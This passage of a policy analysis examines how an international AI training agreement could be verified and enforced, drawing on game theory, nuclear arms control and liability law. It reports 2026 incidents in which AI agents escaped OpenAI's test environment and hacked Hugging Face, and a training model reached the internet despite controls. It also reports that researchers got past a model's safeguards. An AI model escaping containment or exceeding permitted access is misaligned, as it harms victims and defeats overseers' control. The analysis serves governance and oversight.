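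Several simplifications in Gan's game make an agreement look easier than it would be in reality. Every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms or disputes about evidence. The monitoring cost covers money and effort but leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspections expose. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so if each country expects the other to cheat, both do. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that weak monitoring encourages this fear, because states are tempted to cheat first when they expect others to cheat.

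Other omissions work the opposite way. The game covers only one round of decisions, but countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it. Gan also treats the growth of compute as given. An agreement that capped each country's chips would slow that growth and allow more time for detection, but it would then depend on controls that act before a training run.

The exact dates are not very reliable. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in all of Gan's variations that start with a window. It depends only on a secret programme being able to use chips added during the pause.

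### Nuclear standards for timely detection

The IAEA bases its goals for timely detection roughly on how long a state would need to turn a material into weapon parts. It aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, or within three months if the material is in spent fuel. For low-enriched or natural uranium, the goal is one year. But the agency estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal in about ten days, well within the one-month goal.

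If the parties to an AI agreement set deadlines as the IAEA does, they would have months to find an undeclared data centre but perhaps only days to find a completed model. The owner of an undeclared data centre, like the holder of low-enriched uranium, still has months of work ahead. A completed model is closer to plutonium metal, because its owner may want to test it but can copy and run the weights at once.

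The IAEA's deadlines stay fixed because the time needed to convert plutonium does not fall each year. In Gan's model, the time available to detect a breakout shrinks as the agreement goes on. A follower that broke out at month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months, so detection ten months after the breakout would meet a one-year deadline but come too late. Gan suggests that a long agreement could tighten its detection standard over time or schedule an earlier restart.

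The United States and the Soviet Union had no such table of deadlines. American negotiators in the 1970s asked for "adequate" verification, which meant detecting any cheating large enough to matter in time to respond. Critics thought this too lenient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Reagan years, attacked the assumption that small violations were irrelevant because the secret advantage would be insignificant. It claimed that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and gave the SS-25 missile as an example. (The Soviet government said the missile was a permitted modernisation of an older one.)

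The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, one of its senior arms control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that this meant the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. As worded, this hardly differs from the older standard. In practice, the administration was quicker to call a violation significant and more insistent on inspections on Soviet territory. A 1989 US assessment of the START treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, describes the system that the treaty set up in 1991 as designed to build confidence in compliance.

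The "effective" standard and Gan's response window both depend on whether a response would still work. But Nitze's definition gives no probability, so a government could read it as requiring near-certain detection or as satisfied by Gan's 32%.

### How much doubt to accept

A government can use technical evidence to estimate how likely it is to miss a breach, but the evidence doesn't settle whether to accept that risk. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of data, from verification, a judgment at the political level about whether a party complies. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued similarly in the preface to a 1985 book on verification that since total certainty is unobtainable, governments have to decide how much evasion would be militarily significant.

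In War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley, an AI scholar at Canada's Western University, illustrates this with a dispute over verifying a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

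Opponents of a test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the ones most favourable to a cheater. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold, about how large an undeclared training run the parties must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. He expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement.

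He also warns that the dispute can escalate. Doubt leads one side to demand more access, which reveals more about the other side's laboratories and military programmes, so the other side restricts access and the doubt grows. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to rule out an agreement from the start. The cost has already doubled for a government if the secrets that inspectors might learn are worth as much to it as the money and effort that inspections take.

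Panda and McKeon think that good verification should help governments avoid planning for the worst case. They note that fear of a Soviet first strike persisted in American strategic planning, and that the corresponding fears in AI are of rogue superintelligence and of a rival that crosses a key threshold first. Uncertainty about what a rival can do encourages choices with serious downsides. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once human extinction is among the outcomes being weighed, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems acceptable, however improbable it is.

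Gan's numbers give this position some support. The 68% applies only if the rival attempts a breakout. If a government puts the chance of an attempt at 7%, the chance of a successful breakout is below 5% even without the extra monitoring. Insisting on the stricter standard would mean no agreement and a race worth 1.0 to each country, whereas the imperfect agreement would be worth 1.64 after monitoring costs. Samore (2018), in *North Korean verification*, reasoned similarly that some uncertainty might be worth accepting to eliminate North Korea's nuclear weapons.

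But deterrence works at 32% only if the rival values the outcomes roughly as the model assumes. A government that misjudges those values may face an attempt it thought unlikely, and that attempt would probably succeed.

The main reply to Panda and McKeon is that an AI lead may be permanent. During the Cold War, a few hidden missiles would not have let either side escape retaliation, so small violations could go unnoticed without disaster. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on this mutual vulnerability, and that a race for lasting dominance in AI might offer no such basis for restraint. Daley also says that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied would be "information, not a warning". If a permanent lead raised the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 10 and left the other values unchanged, the chance of timely discovery would have to reach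 83%. The monitoring burden on each country would then be about 4.0, far above the 1.5 that the agreement is worth.

The strength of this reply depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that broke out at the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader. But the follower's research is much slower, and after the scheduled restart the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for example in a military confrontation. Between two equal countries, cooperation is never worthwhile if a six-month lead is decisive. It is worthwhile until month 12.4 if the lead must be twelve months, and until month 22.8 if it must be eighteen.

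Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth, and governments may disagree. Daley expects that a leader convinced its advantage would last has little reason to join an agreement that gives others warning. The states that sign will probably be the ones that doubt a lead would be permanent. They may change their minds as AI systems improve while the agreement is in force, and their rivals could not detect that change through inspections.

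## Harm that comes before proof

If deterrence fails, others can use the engineer's documents only to punish the state and limit further damage. That is enough for many kinds of harm. For example, a company that sells faulty brakes can compensate its victims once investigators trace the accidents to it. But a prohibited model might cause harm too large for anyone to repay, or make the offender too strong to punish.

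### When punishing later is too weak

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell examines when society can wait for harm and then make the responsible party pay, and when it should set rules in advance. He considers how much the parties know about their own risks compared with a regulator, and what each system costs to run. He also considers two weaknesses of liability: the party might be unable to pay for all the harm, or might never be sued. He concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

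A companion paper by Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the two weaknesses in a formula. A party spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm h, society wants x + p(x)h to be as small as possible. But a party with assets y, and a chance q of facing a suit, minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

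Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an accident, p(x), is 1/(1 + x), where x is the company's spending on precautions in billions of dollars. An accident would do $10 trillion of harm, and the company has assets of $100 billion and a 50% chance of facing a suit. The socially optimal spending would be $99 billion, which would cut the probability to 1%. The company would spend about $6 billion, leaving the probability at 14%. If a suit were certain, it would still spend only $9 billion, and the probability would be 10%.

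Chip logs, transcripts and witnesses can raise q, the chance that the offender has to answer for the harm, but they don't change y, the amount it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it owes. Such a party has too little reason to take care, even when the evidence against it is perfect.

In Shavell's model, combining liability with regulation is generally best, because liability pushes the more dangerous parties to do more than the rules require. But if q or y is low enough, nobody does more than the rules require, and liability adds nothing.

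### Which of these conditions hold for states

Shavell wrote about private parties. A large state has far more money than any company, so in one sense it is less likely to be judgment proof, but its punishment is limited to what the other parties could make it lose. They could freeze its foreign assets or restrict trade, but they could not seize its treasury. The offence may also make the offender harder to punish. A chemical company gains no power from an explosion at its plant, whereas a state that has used a prohibited model for six months may have better weapons and intelligence than when it started.

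A state can also avoid being sued more easily, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Shavell notes that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread over many people. Cyberattacks by a secret model could cause harm that is both.

However, Shavell's formula leaves out harm that a party does to itself. A state that lost control of a model would probably be among the first victims, so it has a reason to take care even without a court. In Gan's game this reason is too weak to prevent a breakout, which doubles the probability of catastrophe but still leaves the country that breaks out better off if nobody responds in time. The other country's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.6, partly because catastrophe is more likely and partly because it loses its share of control.

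The usual argument for liability, that a party knows its own risks better than others do, is also weaker here. Developers know more about their methods than foreign inspectors do, but they cannot be sure how a model will behave until they have trained it. In an extension of Shavell's model, a party that underestimates the risk takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take. A government racing a rival may be prone to underestimating the risk.

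An AI agreement that relied on after-the-fact evidence would save money on enforcement, because the parties would not have to watch every data centre all the time. Shavell (2012) describes a similar saving in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Regulators normally check compliance whether or not any harm occurs, while a court that applies a negligence rule hears a case only after harm. Whether the saving is worth having depends on which harms the parties expect and when those harms would occur.

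### What late proof can still change

| When the harm arises | Main risk | What the other parties could still do after late proof | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The model acts outside its developer's control | Demand a halt to this run or the next one | Damage already done, or a complete loss of control |
| Internal use | The state gains a military or scientific lead | Press for an end to further use | Discoveries, weapons and new models that the state already has |
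| Theft or secret copying | Others run the model | Restrict the chips needed to run it at scale | The existence of the copies |
| Release as an online service | Customers misuse the model | Have the service cut off and trace its users | Harm already done to victims |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone misuses the model | Act against large companies that host it | The publication |

Release as an online service is the case closest to ordinary liability, because the developer keeps the weights and can switch off the service. Loss of control is the case furthest from it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could probably survive even catastrophic misuse, including new biological weapons, but could not recover from AI systems able to disempower it permanently. They work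 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Many researchers think permanent disempowerment is much less likely than they do.

Gan also separates the dangers, by what causes them. *State hazard* comes from using a model that already exists, and it builds up with every month of use. ("State" here means a condition, not a country.) *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in ways its developers did not expect, and it builds up with every gain in capability. At any moment the total is

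[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If both countries pause, progress stops and so does step hazard. State hazard continues, but it falls as researchers learn more about safety. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies it by about 0.36.

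In the report's example, the step hazard of the prohibited run is over by late April, and no later discovery can reduce it. The state hazard has barely begun by then. If that hazard is 1% a month, six months of use starting in July create about a 6% chance of catastrophe before the engineer reaches the embassy. Discovery at the end of September, followed by an immediate shutdown, would have halved that chance.

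The value of late discovery therefore depends on how the danger divides between training and use, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario gives an 18-month race to AI that surpasses human scientists a 75% chance of catastrophe, and assumes that training and use contribute equally. If the other parties could somehow prevent all use of the models but none of the training, the chance would fall to 50%. The same prevention would lower it to 13% if nine tenths of the danger came from use, and to 71% if only one tenth did.

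The timing of the danger within the race is more encouraging for after-the-fact evidence. Gan places three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months, when the models are most capable. If discovery ended both training and use at month 15, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be 29%. A series of runs also gives the other parties several chances to detect a violation, and evidence that comes too late for one run may still prevent a later, more dangerous one.

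### The incidents of 2026

Several events in 2026 showed that AI models can do damage before their developers release them. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, when the two companies compared notes about stolen credentials.

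OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested, limited to the events of 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the breach to its research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI needed a victim's announcement to find out what its agents had done, and a foreign government would have had much less evidence.

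The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an account saying that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem connected to their test. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One possible reason is that the Act generally punishes intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Schneier also suggested that the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. If he is right on both points, the response to an AI accident may depend more on who caused it than on the harm.

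In the second incident, on 20 September, a model in a training run contacted an outside chatbot although OpenAI had meant to cut it off from the internet. The automatic shut-off failed to trigger, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and done more testing. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported the incident a week later. Neither report mentions any damage, so the episode is evidence that controls can fail during training, but not that serious harm followed.

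Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular had told all four in late July, but they informed the public separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames a configuration error and denies that the models subverted safeguards. Some security experts agree that correct settings might have prevented some of the breaches. That explanation makes the models look less alarming, but the victims' systems were still hacked, and a hasty secret project could make the same error.

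None of these companies had broken a training limit, because no limits existed. The incidents give some support to each side on timing. Harm came before release, but it was small enough to repair, and in July it also produced the first proof. A state that hid a prohibited run might be exposed in the same way if its model broke into someone else's computers. But the state would have a strong motive to deny responsibility, and no outside company would be publishing its mistakes.

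### A ban has to name an earlier step

Drafters can make the problem worse by defining what they prohibit by its consequences. Some proposals would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks, but define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a lawyer objects that nobody could enforce such a ban until the outcome had occurred, and by then no one would be left to enforce it. Supporters could answer that "could lead to" refers to a risk, but a court or inspector would then have to judge the risk of a particular model, and the definition specifies nothing they could measure.

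Ordinary law often uses vague terms and leaves courts to settle them afterwards. The lawyer thinks this works because society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial. But an AGI ban would fail if companies avoided it 80% of the time, as they avoid tax by staying just inside the law. So the law should impose liability at an earlier step, regardless of intent or outcome. European data protection law already allows fines for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data, and US export law punishes supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

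The post's main precedent is nuclear. It lists 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km as thresholds that treaties prohibit, but the first two are quantities that the IAEA uses to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from an informal export-control arrangement. The figures still support the narrower point that governments found it easier to work with kilograms and kilometres than with a weapon's potential to end civilisation.

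The lawyer would set the thresholds by capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically, and fears that companies would evade a compute limit. But capability thresholds would do little to prevent harm during training, because only a compute threshold can apply before a run starts.

Scher and colleagues base their limits on compute. Their draft agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, they deliberately set the limit below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model already in public use. The hidden data centre in the example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours. With a limit that low, the legal breach comes well before most of the danger, but a cluster of 320 H100-equivalents could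 also pass it in eight weeks, and inspectors would have far more trouble finding a cluster that small.

### Copies, and use at scale

Even with a precise rule, a model that has spread cannot be retrieved. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a state has made 100 copies and inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is only 37%, and they would have no way to confirm it. Publication is even harder to reverse, because the people who download the weights may live in countries outside the agreement. The companies behind the Chinese models that Unemployment Labs examined in November had published the weights. This allowed the group to trace the models' chips, but it also means that no government can now withdraw the models.

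But running a copy on a large scale takes many chips. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP per token. At half their top speed, the 32,000 H100-equivalents in the example could run about 320,000 copies at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. Sixteen H100s, about the fewest that could hold the model in memory, could run 160. (Real systems are slower, but the ratio would be similar.) If the other parties proved the breach in December and got the data centre shut down, the state could keep the weights but lose almost all of the work the model was doing.

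The best argument that late proof still has value is that much of the danger governments worry about, such as automated weapons research or hacking campaigns against thousands of targets, depends on many copies of an AI working for months. The harm accumulates, like Gan's state hazard, so stopping the work in December prevents the harm it would have done in January.

The reply is weaker for harms that need only a few copies, such as help with designing a pathogen. It also does not cover what the state gained before December. The ministries would keep six months of research results, and they could have distilled the prohibited model into a smaller one, using little enough computing to stay within the limit.

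## Bans on deployment

The state in the example breaks the limit on training once, and by late April nobody can undo that. If it has also promised never to use a model trained in breach of the limit, it breaks that promise every day the model runs. The engineer's documents come too late to stop the training but in time to stop further use. A ban on *deployment* (putting a trained model to use) therefore looks like the natural fallback when the parties to an agreement can't be sure of catching training runs in progress.

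Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how much the fallback helps deterrence. A breakout that nobody answers in time is worth 3.2 to the state, against 2.5 for complying, so the chance of timely discovery has to be at least 32% to deter it. If late proof always arrives and stopping the model's use then leaves the state with only 2.8, the required chance drops to 17%. If late proof arrives only half the time, it is 25%. If late proof always arrived and stopping the use cut the state's payoff to 2.5, the ban would deter without any timely discovery.

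The wording of the ban affects how much an accuser has to prove. If the ban covers "models trained in breach of the limit", the accuser must first show how large the training run was, often from poor evidence. A ban on large models that are not on an approved list would be easier to enforce. Developers would have to show how they trained a model before it was listed, and an accuser would only have to show that a state was running a large unlisted model.

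Either version depends on outsiders noticing the use and on someone being able to end it.

### Services open to the public

A public service is the easiest use of a model to detect, because anyone with an account, including a foreign embassy, can query it. Good answers reveal little about how the developer trained the model, however. A public service is also the easiest use to stop, because the developer can cut off every customer at once.

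The United States forced such a shutdown in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5 for the public, with safeguards against its use in hacking, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either one, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company disabled both models for all customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

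Lutnick acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. His letter, seen by Reuters, cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which weaker models could also find. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

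The order's legal basis was new and open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, which Commerce had apparently never used before, and on a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. But Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that private letters of this kind are fairly common in the chip trade, but that one this broad is unprecedented.

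On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted all the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

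One letter ended public use of a leading model within hours, and that speed is encouraging for an AI agreement. But an order about foreigners also cut off Americans, and pressure to reverse it grew quickly. The model had been public for only three days, yet more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that the models might be running inside their internal tools and automated agents, some of which switch to the newest model without anyone choosing it. A prohibited model that had been on the market for six months would have many more customers who depended on it, so governments would find it harder to insist on a shutdown. That is a reason to settle the rule in advance. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments,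 but through a transparent process set out in statute.

The US could give this order because Anthropic is an American company. The European Union can also act against foreign companies that sell in Europe. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). It may first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments offered there binding. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand documents, evaluate models directly (with access to source code if necessary) and impose fines (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

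The Act does not forbid large training runs, so exceeding a treaty's limit would not in itself break the Act. A developer that hid a run or understated its size would probably break its documentation duties, which would give the Commission a reason to act. The Commission might not act quickly, however. Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, thought the office in charge had far too few staff, and cited a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise these models. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a similar law for online platforms, the Commission opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

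### Sales to selected customers

A developer can also sell access to a few vetted customers. In June OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request and supplied it first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

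In that arrangement the developer's government knows who has the model, while other governments may know only that it exists. If the state in the example supplied its model to a dozen arms manufacturers, each would have good commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. The other parties would probably depend on a whistleblower again, though every new customer adds people who could become one.

If customers run the model on their own computers, stopping these sales takes more work than closing a public service, because inspectors would need the seller's customer list and then access to each customer. If customers only send queries to the developer's servers, the developer can end the service in one step, and the main difficulty is proving that it has. In both cases, customers keep whatever they designed or discovered with the model's help.

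### Published weights

Everyone can see when a model's weights are published. But publication happens once, like the training run, and a later order to stop cannot bring back the copies. A ban can still reach the large companies that offer the published model as a service. For example, the Commission could order the model off the European market, and cloud companies in the agreement's member states could refuse to host it.

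### Closing markets to uncertified countries

The EU's power applies to one model at a time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying market exclusion to whole countries. An International AI Organization would check whether a country's laws and enforcement meet international standards, and would certify the country instead of its companies or models. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, and certification might require both bans. The proposal is based partly on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

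One advantage of this when evidence arrives late is that the organisation could withdraw a country's certificate for failing to supervise its developers or refusing an inspection, without having to prove that a run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The country would also lose much more than sales of the prohibited model.

But customs officers would struggle to tell which goods depended on which AI system, and a ban on everything from a large economy would hurt the importers too. A government considering a breakout would know this and might doubt that the others would impose the ban. The proposal also covers only civilian AI. A state that trained a model for its military laboratories might lose its certificate over the hidden data centre, but it could keep using the model if it thought the lead was worth the lost trade.

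### Internal deployment

From July, the ministries and military laboratories in the example use the model without customers, announcements or a public website. They might use it to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks, plan operations or design weapons. They might also use it to develop the next model, which could matter most in a competition between states.

A prohibited model that helps with this work could let its owner avoid another prohibited run. If it finds more efficient training methods between July and December, the state could use them for a run below 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be legal. A ban on the old model would not cover the new one unless the agreement also forbade models developed with a prohibited model's help, and such help would be very hard to prove.

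To outsiders, internal use of a model can look like any other computing, and its volume would not stand out. At the rate estimated earlier for the example's data centre, 320,000 copies producing 50 tokens a second each, the work from July to late December would come to about 240 trillion tokens. That is half of what Google processed in a month, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. Officials who use the model may see only a chat window and not know which model is behind it. Unusually skilled cyberattacks or a run of scientific results might raise suspicion, but they could have other explanations.

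Stopping internal use normally requires an order from the government that benefits from it. The two existing powers would not help much. The US order of June restricted some use inside Anthropic because it covered foreign employees, but the company's American staff could keep using the models without a licence. According to European Commission guidance, the EU's rules apply to providers that place a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A foreign ministry that runs its own model at home does not place it on that market. The EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

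An AI agreement would therefore have to ban all use of a prohibited model, because a ban on "release" or "placing on the market" would leave the ministries' use legal. Even this ban would need an exception for testing, since inspectors may want to learn what a model can do. The state could then call six months of work in its ministries testing. One answer is to allow testing only at a declared site, with inspectors present and an end date. The state in the example would have no such site for its secret model, so any use would be a breach.

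The ban takes away less if the gains come early. If the model's main value is a list of software vulnerabilities it found in its first month, ending its use in December removes almost none of that value. In Gan's terms, late proof might leave the state with 3.1 instead of 2.8, and the ban would lower the chance of timely discovery needed for deterrence only from 32% to 29%.

### Checking what a data centre runs

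After a breach, the state might offer to keep its data centres open and run only approved models on them. The other parties would want to check this. Baker and colleagues divide this kind of checking into two tasks: confirming that the state's declared uses of known chips are accurate, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so their analysis would not cover smaller uses of a prohibited model.

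For the first task, inspectors could recompute a sample of the model's outputs. The operator declares which model it is running, and devices on the data centre's cables record the questions and answers. Inspectors run the declared model on a random sample of the recorded questions and compare the answers. They would do this on a small cluster that both sides trust, as in Shavit's scheme. If 1% of the answers came from an unapproved model, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

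Limits on the links between machines would add a second check. Chips in different racks (cabinets of servers) exchange around 400 gigabytes a second during training, while a model answering questions mostly sends and receives text. The post cited above for Google's token count estimates this text traffic at around 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, based on Google processing 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million of them, or about 6,000 tokens a second per rack. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore leave room for normal work. It would also slow down swapping models, because loading an unapproved model of one terabyte would take almost four months. Inspectors could let approved models in through a separate fast channel.

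The post compares five checks and estimates whether governments could put each one securely in place with a year's notice.

| Check | What it does | Feasible with a year's notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between racks | Leaves links at roughly internet speed | Yes |
| Capping each rack's traffic | Lets text through and little else | Yes |
| Recomputing sampled outputs | Tests whether the declared model gave the answers | Probably, but perhaps not precisely enough |
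| Wiping the chips' memory regularly | Deletes any model that should not be there | Maybe impractical |
| Accounting for computation or memory | Tests whether the declared work uses nearly all the capacity | Probably, but nobody has shown a robust version |

Precision is the main unsolved problem. The same model does not always give exactly the same output twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. In current prototypes, about 1% of a data centre's output could escape the check, and a larger sample doesn't remove that margin. At a declared site the size of the example, 1% of the output is the work of 3,200 copies of the model. The post's standard is to cut the margin to 0.01%, which would be 32 copies, or else either to wipe memory every few minutes or to account for more than 95% of the computation. It sets these standards for a related purpose, slowing secret training, and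 reports that no prototype had met any of them.

A later note in the post is more hopeful, with working prototypes of some of the checks expected within months, but this is one person's judgment after about a week of research and deserves limited weight. Baker and colleagues also think such checks are plausible, but they say researchers still have to develop or build several components, including the analysis of recorded traffic, the trusted clusters and the tamper-proof enclosures. Because equipment that can also shut down a data centre gives great power to whoever controls it, they suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

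The second task, ruling out undeclared uses, is harder because none of these checks works in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. According to the post, past intelligence estimates of hidden tanks, warheads and similar assets had a median error of 15%. It says chips would probably be easier to count, but that other governments still probably couldn't tell whether China had moved 5% of its computing capacity to secret sites. In a country with one million H100-equivalents, 5% would be 50,000, more than the hidden data centre in the example holds. Even with perfect checks on every known data centre, the state would have enough hidden capacity to keep using the model, unless the other parties also had a reliable list of its chips.

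## Duties to declare and keep records

The checks in the last section work only at data centres that inspectors know about, and at first the states themselves have to identify most of these. An agreement can require each party to declare its facilities and large training runs, keep records of them and hand over the records on request.

Such duties also make a late accusation easier to prove. The state in the example can deny that its run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by claiming that its chips ran slowly. Suppose the agreement also required parties to declare any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the limit. To deny breaking this rule, the state would have to claim that its chips averaged about 3% of their top speed, which few governments would believe of such an expensive data centre. The accusers would have to show only that a run above 10²⁵ FLOP took place and that the state never declared it, and they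 can check their own files for a declaration. They would not have to show that the run broke the limit or that the model is dangerous.

### What a party might have to disclose

| Disclosure | When it is due | What others could test it against a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration before a run | Before training starts | Chip records, building records and witnesses that point to a run nobody declared |
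| Notice on crossing a threshold | Days or weeks after the total passes a set number | The developer's logs, which date the crossing |
| Retained records | During the run and for some years afterwards | Whether the records exist and are unaltered |
| Incident report | Hours or days after an accident | The victim's own records, if there was a victim |
| Compute account | Every few weeks or months | Chip inventories, electricity meters and cloud companies' bills |

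Requirements to declare training runs in advance and retain records remain the most useful over time. If a state fails to file a declaration in January, it is still missing in December. If the state also promised to keep training records for ten years, it must either produce them and admit to the run, or break that promise too. Incident reporting requirements are the least useful, because a party can only report what it has noticed, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed.

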